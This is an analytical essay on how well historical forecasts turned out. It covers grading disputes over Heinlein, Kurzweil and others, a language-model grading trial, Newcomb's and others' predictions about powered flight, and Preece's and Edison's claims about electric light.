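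Heinlein's 1949 forecast of space travel shows how much context can change a grade. "Space travel we will have," he wrote, "not fifty years from now, but much sooner." Arb marked this wrong. A reader objected that the first satellite went up eight years later, which would make Heinlein right. Arb's data collector replied that the passage was about mass travel, because Heinlein had just described an elderly aunt who had retired to the Moon and wanted her family to visit. The reader later found the book and partly conceded the point.

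Another of Heinlein's predictions remained in dispute. He said that interplanetary travel was waiting at the front door, cash on delivery: "It's yours when you pay for it." Arb took this as a promise of commercial flights and graded it as wrong. The reader took it as a conditional claim that the technology would be ready for anyone willing to fund it, and pointed to Heinlein's 1965 comment that "now we are paying for it". But that conditional claim is almost impossible to prove false, because a lack of travel can always be blamed on a lack of money.

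The reader did persuade Arb to change another grade, from right to ambiguous, for Heinlein's prediction that a continent-wide electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Overall assessments of Heinlein's predictions also differ. The critic Justin Rye thought his predictions for 2000 laughably inaccurate, while the novelist John C. Wright, in *Robert Heinlein's famous predictions*, calls them bold and accurate on the whole. Wright also excuses the inaccurate ones as reasonable guesses, which assesses Heinlein's judgment at the time rather than his accuracy.

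A plain hit rate also ignores how difficult the predictions were. Under Armstrong's instructions, "Computers will get faster" counted simply as a true prediction. Karnofsky mentions two other papers with overall accuracy rates of 76% and 37%, and he found those rates hard to interpret for the same reason.

### Is the record "fine"?

Karnofsky argues that, across these studies, people often get 40–50% of their interesting predictions right, even decades ahead and with little apparent effort. He was answering people who dismiss all long-range forecasts, including those about advanced AI, because they believe nobody can foresee anything so far ahead. Many forecasters were badly overconfident, but he treats that as a separate failing, since a person can have real insight and still overstate it. He calls the three writers' collective record "mediocre" but not "hopeless", and thinks it is good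 enough to make more careful forecasts worth considering. He admits that he has no benchmark for "fine" and that others might interpret the same data differently.

Luu's main complaint is that Karnofsky repeatedly rounded up when scoring the forecasts. Karnofsky left near misses out of the total and accepted the credit Arb gave to passages that Luu would not have graded at all. One said that society "may well" make full use of the computer's ability to foster creativity, and another was a series of questions about what computers might do to professional sport. Luu also would not have graded predictions that an existing trend would grow somewhat stronger.

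The complaint about near misses is correct, but its effect is modest. Counting all the predictions Arb graded as ambiguous as misses cuts the three writers' combined hit rate from 44% to 37%. Luu accepts that even then they did much better than the futurists he graded. The complaint about vague sentences could matter more, but nobody has regraded Arb's whole sample under Luu's rules.

Luu also objected to how Karnofsky used the 2020 ratings of Kurzweil's predictions. About 12% of the ratings were "true", but Luu says that adding up ratings is meaningless when volunteers could skip statements. He averaged the ratings for each statement instead, and found that only three of the 105 averages (3%) rounded to "true".

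Luu's alternative, averaging, pulls scores toward the middle whenever graders disagree. If two-thirds of them say "true" and a third say "weakly false", the statement comes out as "weakly true". By Luu's method only 32 statements, about 30%, round to "false", although more than half of the individual ratings were "false". So averaging understates the clear hits (3%) as well as the clear misses (30%). Skipping can't have mattered much either, since 24 of the 34 volunteers rated everything, and Armstrong found that leaving out the four who had skipped around didn't change the results to two significant figures. Luu's criticism applies better to the 2013 exercise, where each statement had about three ratings on average.

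They also disagree about how much credit boldness deserves. Kurzweil's defenders say that a low hit rate is respectable when the predictions are daring. Luu replies that this holds only if the correct predictions are daring too, and that Kurzweil's mostly weren't. For example, Kurzweil correctly predicted that there would be no global economic collapse and that cochlear implants would be widely used, but use of the implants was already growing steadily in 1999. Karnofsky also found some of Heinlein's hits as obvious as the claim that nobody would travel through time. Luu's objection doesn't apply to Asimov and Clarke, who did at least as well on their hard predictions as on the rest.

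Some of Karnofsky's readers questioned the choice of writers. Novelists whose imagined futures soon looked silly may have dropped out of the canon, and Asimov had a second career as a popular explainer of science. Both points suggest that the three were better forecasters than typical amateurs. The studies are enough for Karnofsky to reject the view that long-range forecasting is hopeless, but they don't justify relying on a single confident forecast, because more than half of the writers' clear predictions were wrong even under lenient rules.

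### Grading with language models

Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, too long to repeat for many authors. In *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?*, Spicer (2025) announced an attempt to automate the work with language models. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* describes the trial, which used one newspaper article by Asimov that Arb had already graded.

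OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted 6 to 17 predictions from the same article on different runs. Its reasoning model o1 was more consistent, extracting 12 to 17. In a representative run, the system found 15 predictions and Arb found 14. A separate language model call matched ten of Arb's predictions to the system's, and the system had given seven of those ten the same grade as Arb.

Agreement on seven out of ten is weak evidence, because with so few cases the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. Spicer had also adjusted the instructions several times to bring the model's grades closer to Arb's, so the article was no longer an independent test. Arb's grades are also open to dispute, as the argument over Heinlein shows, and a model that matched them perfectly would repeat any mistakes in them.

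Language models grade forecasts better when the question is precise from the start. More recently, a system of web-research agents wrote 1,499 forecasting questions with fixed dates and conditions and resolved them several months later. Its developers estimated that about 95% of the resolutions were correct. A sentence from 1949 about space travel breathing down our necks has no fixed date or conditions, so any grader must first decide what it meant.

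### The missing skeptics

Nearly everyone in these studies was included for predicting change. Kahn and Wiener's book also lists ten "radical possibilities" that they did not believe would happen by 2000, if ever, but Albright's panel graded only the hundred developments they had predicted.

Some of the enthusiasts' predictions were skeptical. Asimov forecast that only unmanned ships would have reached Mars by 2014, and Karnofsky noticed that many of Clarke's correct predictions were, in effect, that progress would be unexciting. Caplan comes closest to a scored skeptic because he mostly bets against dramatic claims, but he chooses his bets, and many have nothing to do with technology. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analysed the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI alongside Kurzweil's predictions. Its five cases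 were chosen because they were famous, so they can't be used to calculate a hit rate for skeptics.

Inverting the enthusiasts' scores gives the score of only a hypothetical skeptic who denied every forecast. Such a skeptic would have been right about 55 of Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations, but only about a fifth of those in computing. Giving each innovation a 1% chance would have produced a Brier score of 0.44, about as bad as Kahn and Wiener's own. By Luu's grades, someone who denied all of Kurzweil's predictions would have been right 93% of the time.

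No actual skeptic made those forecasts, though. Denying that something will happen by 2009 is much safer than saying it will never happen, and skeptics often said "never". They also chose which technologies to doubt, and might have rejected human hibernation while accepting the business computer. Their hit rate has to be calculated from their own published statements.

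## Powered flight

Simon Newcomb's 1901 article in *McClure's* contains several claims besides the famous one that a flying machine needs a new metal or a new force. It also gives his reasons, so a scorer can grade the conclusion and see where the argument failed.

### Newcomb's scaling argument

Newcomb asked readers to imagine two flying machines of the same design, one twice as large as the other in every dimension. Weight is proportional to volume, so the larger machine weighs 2³ = 8 times as much. Its wings have only 2² = 4 times the surface, so each square foot must hold up twice the weight. He thought flying animals followed the same rule, since most are insects and none is larger than the condor. He concluded that the first machine to fly would be the smallest possible, made by a watchmaker and carrying nothing heavier than an insect.

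Newcomb expanded the argument in an October 1903 essay, which he later reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields of Popular Science* (1906). He imagined a watchmaker building a flying machine that could carry a button. A copy twice the size might carry two or three buttons, he wrote, but not four. If the first machine weighs half as much as its button, for example, the two together weigh as much as 1.5 buttons. The copy can lift four times that, or 6 buttons, but it weighs as much as 4, so it can carry only two. A copy four times the original size weighs as much as 32 buttons and can lift only 24, so it cannot fly.

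This arithmetic assumes that all the machines fly at the same speed. The lift on a wing is

L = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the wing area, and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. Lift grows with the square of speed. The doubled machine has eight times the weight on four times the wing, so it needs v² to double, which means flying √2 or about 1.4 times as fast. A machine k times as large has to fly √k times as fast.

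| Size | Speed | Weight of machine (in buttons) | Lift (in buttons) | Buttons carried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 32 | 24 | Cannot take off |
| 4 | 2 | 32 | 96 | 64 |

By the 1890s, engineers already used the rule that the speed needed to stay up rises with the square root of the weight carried per square foot of wing. In the *Conclusion* to *Progress in Flying Machines* (1894), Octave Chanute compared a swallow, with 3.62 square feet of wing per pound of body, and a male duck, with 0.44. The duck's wings carry about eight times as much weight per square foot. Chanute calculated that, at the same wing angle, the swallow needs 23 miles an hour to stay up and the duck 66. The duck's speed is 2.9 times the swallow's, which is the square root of the ratio of their loadings. A Boeing 747 carries about a hundred times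 as much weight per square foot of wing as the Wrights' first aeroplane did, so it needs about ten times the speed in air of the same density.

Flying faster takes more power, and Newcomb's argument is right on this point. If drag stays in proportion to weight, the doubled machine has eight times the drag at 1.4 times the speed, so it needs about 11 times the power. Its engine weighs only eight times as much, so each pound of engine has to deliver at least 1.4 times the power. But engines were improving by much more than that. According to Chanute, the lightest steam engines in use in 1890 weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, and by 1894 the inventor Hiram Maxim had built one that weighed 8 pounds per horsepower.

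By 1903 Newcomb had written that a plane tilted at any given angle has some speed at which it will bear "any required weight", and that a wing ten feet square could carry a man at a few hundred feet a second. He then presented the scaling law as a more fundamental difficulty, although he had already described how speed could overcome it. His remaining worry was landing, because a machine held up only by its speed will fall when it slows down. Larger wings greatly reduce that problem. Wilbur Wright described plans for a machine with 500 square feet of wing, five times the area in Newcomb's example, in a December 1902 letter reprinted in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*. The Wrights' best flight a year later covered over half a mile through the air in 59 seconds, according to American Heritage, or about 45 feet a second.

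The argument's second flaw is the assumption that a larger machine must copy the design of a smaller one. Alexander Graham Bell pointed this out, and Newcomb agreed, adding that he had meant his law only for machines "on the same model throughout". For example, stacking one wing above another, as Maxim and Chanute had both done by then, adds surface without making any wing longer.

Newcomb's idea of a suitable metal suggests he was picturing the wrong structure. He wanted a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick, as stiff as a board and weighing no more than a ton. Aluminium comes close to that weight, but a sheet that thin would flop. The Wrights stretched cloth over wooden frames and braced two wings together with wire. A braced frame gets its stiffness from its depth, so it doesn't need an extraordinary material.

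### Newcomb's other claims

The prediction about the watchmaker was already wrong when it was published. Chanute reported that Samuel Langley's 1896 models, which weighed about 25 pounds, had made three flights of about three-quarters of a mile each.

In 1888 the naturalist Joseph Le Conte had already appealed to birds to argue that a flying machine was "physically impossible". He reasoned that no animal much heavier than 50 pounds can fly, that animals are far more effective machines than any we can hope to build, and that a flying machine with its engineer must weigh at least 300 pounds. The premise that animals are more effective than machines soon became doubtful. Chanute estimated that a bird's flight muscles weigh about 20 pounds per horsepower in ordinary flight and 5 or 6 in a short burst, so Maxim's engine already weighed less per horsepower than a bird's muscles did in ordinary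 flight.

Newcomb was also wrong that a machine could carry only its owner. Early in 1908 the Wrights offered the American army a machine that would carry two men, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Wilbur and Orville Wright*. They took up their first passenger that May.

He also wrote that any breakdown of the machinery in the air would be "necessarily fatal", since a flying machine cannot float like a ship during repairs. That was wrong too, because an aeroplane can glide after its engine fails, which gives the pilot a chance to land. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal had made more than 2,000 glides by 1896, and Langley's models had come down safely with nobody aboard. Gliding was still dangerous, and Lilienthal died when a gust overturned him.

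Newcomb was right about dirigibles, which never became ordinary carriers. He closed by forecasting that twentieth-century progress would follow "lines that no one can anticipate". This deserves partial credit, because there were many surprises, but flight was the kind of long-standing problem he expected to stay unsolved. His historical evidence was also weak. He claimed that the wisest person of 1801, asked to imagine the future, would have named the flying machine but not the steamship or the railway. But in 1791 the physician and poet Erasmus Darwin had already predicted that steam would "drag the slow barge, or drive the rapid car", and had put a flying chariot in the next lines.

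### Melville, Kelvin and the *New York Times*

Rear Admiral George Melville, an authority on engines, was the US Navy's engineer-in-chief for sixteen years. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Rear Admiral George Wallace Melville* (1948) credits him with the propulsion machinery of more than 150 ships. In December 1901 he wrote that, for commercial purposes, man was "no nearer fulfillment than he was ages ago" (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Unquote*, 2012). In the same article he saw "no basis" for hopes of using dirigibles or flying machines in commerce or as weapons.

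Melville's judgment counts as wrong because he offered it as guidance about the future, and by the end of 1914 an airline had carried paying passengers in Florida and both sides in the First World War were flying aeroplanes over the front. Read literally, though, he was describing the evidence of 1901 and not ruling anything out for good.

Pritchard's *Major B. F. S. Baden-Powell, Honorary Fellow* (1956) explains how Lord Kelvin came to write his letter of December 1896. The Aeronautical Society had just over £5 in the bank, six of its eleven council members had resigned, and its new secretary, Baden Baden-Powell, was inviting leading scientists to join. Kelvin refused without giving a physical argument. He was wrong to dismiss everything except ballooning, but partly right to expect no good results from "any of the trials we hear of". Maxim, Langley and the French inventor Clément Ader all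 failed to get a full-sized machine to fly properly, but the gliding trials of the 1890s taught the Wrights a great deal.

A few months later, Baden-Powell made his own forecast that aerial navigation would "very probably" be prominent in the next great war. He asked what Londoners would say when an enemy airship carrying dynamite hovered over St Paul's. German airships bombed London in 1915.

On 9 October 1903, two days after Langley's man-carrying machine first crashed, the *New York Times* suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working flying machine in one million to ten million years. Orville Wright wrote in his diary the same day that he and his brother had started assembling their own. They flew it 69 days later. The figure was obviously a joke, but the *Times* also gave a serious reason for its pessimism, the same one Newcomb gave, which was the ratio of weight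 to strength in known materials.

### The Wrights' own forecasts

In a speech accepting a medal in Paris in November 1908, Wilbur Wright admitted that in 1901 he had told Orville that men would not fly for 50 years. He said the experience had discouraged him from making predictions. The only evidence for the remark is his own recollection seven years later, in a speech where a failed forecast made an entertaining story. The remark is plausible, though, because the brothers' 1901 glider had performed badly.

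If the story is accurate, Wilbur was confident that flight was feasible but skeptical that it would come soon. He had written to his father in 1900 that "it is my belief that flight is possible", and by the end of 1902 he was planning to add a motor. Nobody had better information about how close flight was, yet he overestimated the wait by a factor of about 25.

The Wright brothers were also too skeptical about later aircraft. Around 1908 Orville called an Atlantic flight "out of the question" because he thought a larger craft could not carry enough fuel. Two British airmen flew the Atlantic non-stop in 1919. In a letter of 1907 Wilbur dismissed the helicopter as "worthless when done", partly because it would fall "with deathly violence" if its engine stopped. Newcomb had made the same mistake about the aeroplane. Air rushing up through a descending helicopter's rotor keeps the rotor turning,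 so a trained pilot can land without power.

Orville then erred in the other direction. Sunday Magazine's *Orville Wright Says 10,000 Airplanes Would End the War Within Ten Weeks* summarises a newspaper article of 1 July 1917 in which he urged the United States to build a vast air fleet. The magazine judges the prediction overly optimistic because American factories turned out 12,000 aeroplanes a year and the war went on. But most of those aeroplanes never reached the front, where American squadrons had well under a thousand when the war ended in November 1918, sixteen months after the article. Orville's forecast that the war would end within ten weeks can't be graded, because the fleet it depended on was never deployed. The article also claimed that the country could build such a fleet quickly, which was too optimistic if it meant aircraft fit for combat.

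### Langley and Maxim

Langley was right that his models had proved mechanical flight practicable. His full-sized machine failed partly because of a scaling problem close to the one in Newcomb's law. Chanute thought the machine looked like an enlargement of the models, which "would make it very frail", though he blamed the launching gear for the crashes. He compared the mistake to using the design of a ten-foot bridge for a hundred-foot span. Newcomb's scaling argument was a sound warning against simply enlarging a model, but he had used it to rule out flight altogether.

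Maxim spent about $100,000 on a steam-powered machine that weighed 8,000 pounds and had 4,000 square feet of wing. In 1894 he ran it along a track, with a second track above to keep it from rising. At 36 miles an hour the air carried its whole weight. On the last run the machine bent its axles and tore up about 100 feet of the upper track before Maxim's crew shut off the steam. He had hoped for a total lift of seven tons with 5,500 square feet of wing, more than the machine had in this test, so the result can't settle whether he was right. The test did show that a steam engine and existing materials could lift a machine built for three men.

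Newcomb knew about the experiment and argued that Maxim's failure to follow it up was a sign that the remaining difficulties were insurmountable. Chanute thought that Maxim, Ader and Langley had all failed because their machines lacked stability, and that they might otherwise have flown. His narrower diagnosis turned out to be correct. The Wrights spent three years learning to control gliders before they fitted an engine.

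### What the aeroplane would be for

In *Anticipations* (1901), the novelist H. G. Wells wrote that an aeroplane would "very probably before 1950" have flown and come home safely, and that people would then immediately apply it to war. The first prediction came true more than forty years before 1950, so even a well-known enthusiast did not see how near flight was. The second also came true, but more slowly than he predicted. The US War Department turned the Wrights away in 1905, and armies first used aeroplanes in a war in 1911.

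Chanute ended his 1904 paper with a list of likely uses for flying machines. He expected the first to be military, mainly scouting, and he also mentioned sport, carrying messages and reaching cliffs and other inaccessible places. Those forecasts were good. But he argued against commercial carriers from the same law of cubes and squares that Newcomb used, and he thought the machines could never carry fuel for long single journeys or lift a store of explosives. He was wrong about the explosives, since a German bomber dropped a one-tonne bomb on London in 1918.

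Chanute understood the effect of speed better than Newcomb did. He wrote in 1894 that a small wing at high speed can carry as much as a larger one at lower speed. In 1904 he accepted that faster machines would need less wing surface, but judged that the gain would be too small to matter. His 1894 forecast of 40 to 60 miles an hour soon after the first success was good, but his forecast of eventual speeds of 100 to 150 was too low. He also hoped that fear of attack from the air would make wars much rarer.

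Experts kept using the scaling argument after the Wrights had flown, now to argue that aeroplanes could carry only limited loads. In a 1910 manual on building aeroplanes, W. J. Jackman and Thomas Russell called it "idle to look for a commercial future for the flying machine". They said anyone who expected aeroplanes to go from carrying two passengers to carrying a dozen did not understand the theory. In 1913 Waldemar Kaempfert, managing editor of *Scientific American*, thought an aeroplane would probably never carry more than five to seven people.

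In 1914 the English aviator Claude Grahame-White and a co-author predicted that in twenty years airliners would carry hundreds of passengers from London to New York in under twenty hours. Regular passenger flights across the Atlantic began only in 1939, and aeroplanes that carried several hundred people entered service in 1970. They described the airliner well but expected it decades too early.

### A plane in every garage

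Many enthusiasts expected people to own aeroplanes as they owned cars. The historian Joseph Corn traced this expectation around 1980 in American Heritage's *An Airplane In Every Garage*. In 1897, before anyone had built a working aeroplane, one writer called it the "horseless carriage of the next generation". In 1909 Bell thought the "aerial motor car" was close. Henry Ford showed a tiny single-seater in 1926 but suspended production after a friend died flying one in 1928.

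In 1933 Eugene Vidal, who ran the federal Bureau of Air Commerce, announced that the government would spend $500,000 to produce an all-metal plane selling for $700, about as much as a medium-priced car. Manufacturers thought the price absurd, since the alloy alone would cost $360. They were right, and nobody built the plane. Vidal then commissioned prototypes that put safety ahead of cost. One could also travel on roads, but it reached only 25 miles an hour there, half the comfortable speed of a Ford sedan.

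Expectations for personal planes peaked in 1945. A *Saturday Evening Post* study predicted three to fifteen million of them after the war. The more cautious Civil Aeronautics Administration expected 400,000 to two million by the end of the first peacetime decade. Surveys seemed to support such numbers. In one, 43.5% of professional and business people expected to own a plane.

Americans bought 33,254 personal planes in 1946, five times as many as in any earlier year, and Macy's in New York sold them on the same floor as socks and household appliances. Sales halved in 1947 and again in 1948. Even ten years at the 1946 rate would have added only about 330,000 planes, fewer than the lowest official forecast. When Corn wrote, Americans still had fewer than 100,000 personal aircraft, compared with more than 100 million cars. Planes remained expensive, hard to fly and useless for travelling door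 to door.

Airlines carried about 4.5 billion passengers worldwide in 2019, counting each person once per flight. Skeptics such as Jackman and Russell had denied that a passenger airline business could exist. The enthusiasts in Corn's history were right that enormous numbers of people would fly, but they mostly expected families to fly themselves.

### Grades

The first table lists skeptical claims.

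| Who | When | Claim | Kind | Stated confidence | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelvin | 1896 | No aerial navigation except ballooning | Feasibility | "not the smallest molecule of faith" (about 1%) | Powered flight in 1903 | Wrong |
| Kelvin | 1896 | No good results from current trials | Feasibility | Same | Large powered machines failed; gliders helped the Wrights | Partly right |
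| Newcomb | 1901 | Carrying a man requires a new metal or force | Feasibility | "I have shown" (about 99%) | Wood, cloth and petrol sufficed | Wrong |
| Newcomb | 1901 | The first successful flyer will lift no more than an insect | Feasibility | Flat | Langley's 25-pound models had already flown | Wrong |
| Newcomb | 1901 | A machine can carry only its owner | Feasibility | "could not expect" more | Passengers from 1908 | Wrong |
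| Newcomb | 1901 | Mechanical failure in the air is always fatal | Feasibility | "necessarily" | Aeroplanes can glide down | Wrong |
| Newcomb | 1901 | Dirigibles will not be ordinary carriers | Uptake | "cannot hope" | They never were | Right |
| Newcomb | 1901 | Progress will follow unforeseeable lines | Effect | "leads us to believe" | Many surprises, but also flight | Partly right |
| Melville | 1901 | No basis for hopes of use in commerce or war | Uptake | Flat | Both by 1914 | Wrong |
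| Wilbur Wright | 1901 | No flight for 50 years | Timing | Flat, as recalled in 1908 | Two years | Wrong |
| *New York Times* | 1903 | One to ten million years | Timing | "might" | 69 days | Wrong |
| Chanute | 1904 | No fuel for long single journeys | Feasibility | "can not" | Atlantic crossed non-stop in 1919 | Wrong |
| Orville Wright | About 1908 | No Atlantic flight | Feasibility | "out of the question" | Same | Wrong |
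| Jackman and Russell | 1910 | No commercial future | Uptake | "idle" to expect one | Billions of passengers | Wrong |
| Aircraft makers | 1933 | Nobody can sell an all-metal plane for $700 | Uptake | Absurd, in Corn's summary | Nobody did | Right |

The second lists enthusiastic ones.

| Who | When | Claim | Kind | Stated confidence | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxim | By 1894 | His machine will lift seven tons | Feasibility | "hopes", in Chanute's report | Tested with smaller wings | Ungradable |
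| Chanute | 1894 | 40–60 miles an hour soon after success | Timing | "not unreasonable to expect" | Over 40 by 1909 | Right |
| Chanute | 1894 | Wars will become much rarer | Effect | "glad to believe" | Two world wars, and many since | Wrong |
| Langley | 1897 | Mechanical flight is practicable | Feasibility | Flat | Powered flight in 1903 | Right |
| Baden-Powell | 1897 | Aircraft will be prominent in the next great war | Effect | "very probably" | First World War | Right |
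| Wells | 1901 | A successful aeroplane before 1950 | Timing | "very probably" | 1903 | Right |
| Wells | 1901 | Military use directly afterwards | Uptake | "most assuredly" | First used in war in 1911 | Partly right |
| Chanute | 1904 | The first use will be military | Uptake | "probably" | Armies were the first large buyers | Right |
| Grahame-White | 1914 | Hundreds of passengers per Atlantic flight in 20 years | Timing | "shall be able" | 1970 | Wrong |
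| Orville Wright | 1917 | 10,000 aeroplanes would end the war in ten weeks | Effect | Flat, but conditional | Condition never met | Ungradable |
| Vidal | 1933 | A $700 plane | Uptake | Flat | Never built | Wrong |
| Civil Aeronautics Administration | 1945 | 400,000 to two million personal planes in ten years | Uptake | A range | Under 100,000 around 1980 | Wrong |
| *Saturday Evening Post* | 1945 | Three to fifteen million | Uptake | A range | Same | Wrong |

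The skeptics were right on 2 of 15 claims and the enthusiasts on 5 of 11 gradable ones. Neither figure is a base rate, because many of the quotations come from a collection whose compiler chose them for being memorable. Several of the skeptics' misses rest on the same scaling argument, so they are not independent. The results by type of claim are more informative. Skeptics got none of their eight feasibility claims fully right and both timing claims wrong, but were right on two of four uptake claims. Enthusiasts were right about feasibility and on two of their three timing claims, but on only one of their five uptake claims.

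## Electric light and power

The best-known case against electric light in the home, like Newcomb's case against the flying machine, rested on a scaling law. By 1878 arc lamps, in which current jumps a gap between two carbon rods, lit lighthouses, railway yards and a few streets. They commonly gave as much light as hundreds or thousands of candles, far too much for a room. Engineers therefore wanted to "subdivide" the light by running many small lamps from one generator.

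Smaller lamps would have helped outdoors too. Higgs's *The Electric Light in Its Practical Application* (1879) reports calculations by Liverpool's engineer, George Deacon. An arc lamp of 6,000 candles could light a circle 500 feet across, but about 125 ordinary gas lamps would light it rather better with a total of only 2,000 candles. Deacon also found that electric lighting on the Avenue de l'Opéra in Paris cost about six times as much as gas lamps that lit the road equally well.

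### Preece's argument

William Preece, the Post Office electrician who doubted that the British needed the telephone, argued in the *Philosophical Magazine* in 1879 that extensive subdivision of the electric light was impossible. In Higgs's restatement of the argument, Preece starts with one lamp and a generator driven by a steam engine that does a fixed amount of work, then adds identical lamps until there are n.

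1. The lamps share the same energy, so each gets at most 1/n of it.
2. There is n times as much material to heat. Each lamp runs cooler and gives less light for its heat, which cuts the light by another factor of n.
3. If the lamps are in parallel, each on its own branch between the two supply wires, their combined resistance is only 1/n of a single lamp's. Most of the heat then appears in the generator and the wires, which costs a third factor of n.

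The light from each lamp therefore falls as 1/n² in series, where the lamps follow one another on a single loop, and as 1/n³ in parallel. Ten lamps in parallel would each give a thousandth of the light of one lamp alone. The rule applied only beyond a certain number of lamps, but Higgs puts that number at five or six for two machines then in use. Extensive subdivision is "hopeless", according to the restatement. In a lecture that February, Preece called it "an absolute ignis fatuus", or will-o'-the-wisp.

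Louis Schwendler, who tested arc lamps for Indian railway stations, agreed with him, writing that dividing the light "must result in an engineering failure". Higgs printed both men's conclusions about feasibility, which proved wrong, but in the same book he correctly thought it "beyond doubt" that people would ultimately adopt electric lighting for general purposes.

### The select committee of 1879

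Parliament took up electric lighting that spring. According to Hansard, the select committee also had to consider whether gas companies should be allowed to supply the new light. The chemist Lyon Playfair chaired the committee, and the House of Commons ordered its report to be printed on 13 June.

A parliamentary committee formed in 1879 to study electric lighting reported that scientific witnesses expected it to take a leading part in public and private lighting, while practical witnesses saw serious difficulties in adapting it to everyday use. The committee was cautious about giving electric companies general powers to dig up streets, but it wanted local authorities to be free to experiment. Many lists of failed predictions attribute a much harsher verdict to a parliamentary committee, that Edison's lamp was good enough for Americans but unworthy of practical or scientific men. They date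 it to 1878, when Parliament had no such committee.

Sir William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, was one of the optimists, though he later dismissed flying machines. He told the committee that a copper conductor could carry power from Niagara Falls for hundreds of miles. By 1913 a line in California was carrying hydroelectric power about 240 miles to Los Angeles.

Playfair himself stayed curious. On 27 October 1879 he wrote to Thomas Alva Edison to ask whether the light was ready to show and whether he could visit Edison's laboratory at Menlo Park, New Jersey. Edison had made his first successful carbon lamp only days before.

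### High-resistance lamps

All three of Preece's steps depended on assumptions that Edison could change. A larger engine, or one that burns more coal as customers switch on lamps, removes the fixed limit on energy. A very thin filament has little material to heat and little surface to lose heat from, so it can glow brightly on a small share of the energy.

The third step contains the most important mistake. Suppose the generator keeps a constant voltage E, the generator and wires have a resistance s, and each of n lamps in parallel has a resistance R. The heat produced in each lamp is

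E²R / (R + ns)²

Preece assumed that the lamps' combined resistance would become negligible beside that of the generator and wires. This drops R from the bracket, so the heat in each lamp falls as 1/n². That was reasonable for arc lamps, whose resistance Schwendler measured at roughly one to two ohms. But if R is much larger than ns, adding lamps hardly changes the heat in each one. The table shows the heat in each lamp relative to one lamp burning alone, if s is 0.05 ohms.

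| Lamps in parallel | Lamps of 1 ohm | Lamps of 100 ohms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 49% | 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.04% | 44% |

Even high-resistance lamps dim if enough of them are connected, so a large station also needs generators and mains with very low resistance. Preece had found a real constraint, but the number of lamps it allowed depended on the system's design.

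High-resistance lamps also need less copper in the mains. If a hundred 100-watt lamps have a resistance of 1 ohm each, every lamp needs 10 volts and draws 10 amperes, so the mains carry 1,000 amperes. At 100 ohms, each lamp needs 100 volts and draws 1 ampere, so the mains carry only 100. The power lost as heat in the mains is the square of the current times the resistance of the mains. With mains of 0.05 ohms, the low-resistance lamps would waste 50,000 watts, five times what the lamps use, while the high-resistance lamps would waste 500 watts, or 5%. Cutting the low-resistance system's loss to 5% would take a hundred times as much copper.

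Edison and his mathematician, Francis Upton, worked out this approach over the winter of 1878–79. The carbon lamp of October 1879 met its main requirement, because a thin carbon thread in a vacuum had a resistance of about a hundred ohms.

Others had put carbon in an evacuated bulb before Edison. In a lecture printed in 1880 by *Chemical News and Journal of Physical Science*, his English rival Joseph Swan reminded the audience that he had shown them such a lamp two years earlier. But Swan's early lamps used thick, low-resistance carbon rods, so lighting a whole district with them would have required enormous amounts of copper.

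### Edison's promises

Edison announced success more than a year before he had a practical lamp. "I have it now!" he told a reporter in September 1878, according to the New York Sun's *Edison's Newest Marvel*. The best existing machines ran about ten lights each, and he said he could get "a thousand—aye, ten thousand" from one. He said that in "a few weeks" the public would see how bright and cheap the lights were. At the time he had an idea for stopping a platinum burner from melting, but it never became a commercial lamp.

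Edison took much longer than he had promised. He first showed the carbon lamp to large crowds at the end of 1879, and his first permanent central station, on Pearl Street in New York, opened on 4 September 1882. Its generators ran about 1,200 lamps each, and later machines ran more than ten thousand. He was right that one machine could run many small lights, but wrong to say that he already had the means.

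Some of Edison's engineering estimates were also too optimistic. He said that 15 or 20 generators and a 500-horsepower engine could light all of lower New York, with wires running uptown to the Cooper Institute, about a mile and a half from his proposed site. The Pearl Street station served only part of that area. At the station's ratio of lamps to horsepower, a 500-horsepower engine would have run about 4,500 lamps, fewer than half the number connected to the station by 1884.

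The New York Sun also printed an unattributed calculation that electric light would cost 12 to 15 cents where gas cost $2.50 to $3. In practice, Edison charged about as much as the gas companies, and the station lost money at first.

His broader description of electricity supply was excellent. He foresaw underground wires, a meter in each house, lamps fitted to existing gas fixtures, and the same supply powering lifts, sewing machines and heating stoves. He was also right that people would give up gas lighting, though this took decades. Investors believed him too readily. The New York Herald of 12 October 1878, reprinted as *Electric Lighting*, described a panic in English gas shares as justified. Gas companies survived by selling gas for cooking and heating, and an improved burner, the gas mantle, kept gas lamps competitive into the twentieth century.

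After such a premature announcement, people had some reason to doubt the next one. The Engineer's *January 1880 Edison's electric light* reports that the journal greeted the news of Edison's success with scorn, and recalled a Dickens character who doubts that another character exists. But this time Edison had a working lamp, and visitors to Menlo Park had already seen it.

Preece changed his mind after seeing Edison's system at the Paris electrical exhibition of 1881. He admitted he had been one of the harshest critics and said Edison had solved the problem. By June 1882, when The Spectator discussed another select committee's report, Parliament was considering how towns should get permission for electric lighting. The committee wanted to let them go ahead with simple approval from the Board of Trade.

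### Edison against alternating current

Edison's system used direct current, which flows one way. In the late 1880s competitors led by George Westinghouse began selling alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. A transformer can raise the voltage of alternating current for transmission and lower it again near the customer, and nobody then had an equally simple device for direct current. Sending the same power at 1,000 volts instead of 100 takes a tenth of the current, so it needs a hundredth of the copper for the same percentage loss.

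The Edison Electric Light Company attacked the new alternating-current system in an 1887 pamphlet, *A Warning*, which reprinted accounts of deaths from its high voltages. Edison went further in *The Dangers of Electric Lighting* (1889), written soon after thousands of New Yorkers had watched a man die on overhead wires. He said that he would like to prohibit alternating current entirely, that the system had "no element of permanency", and that companies used high voltages only to spend less on copper and land.

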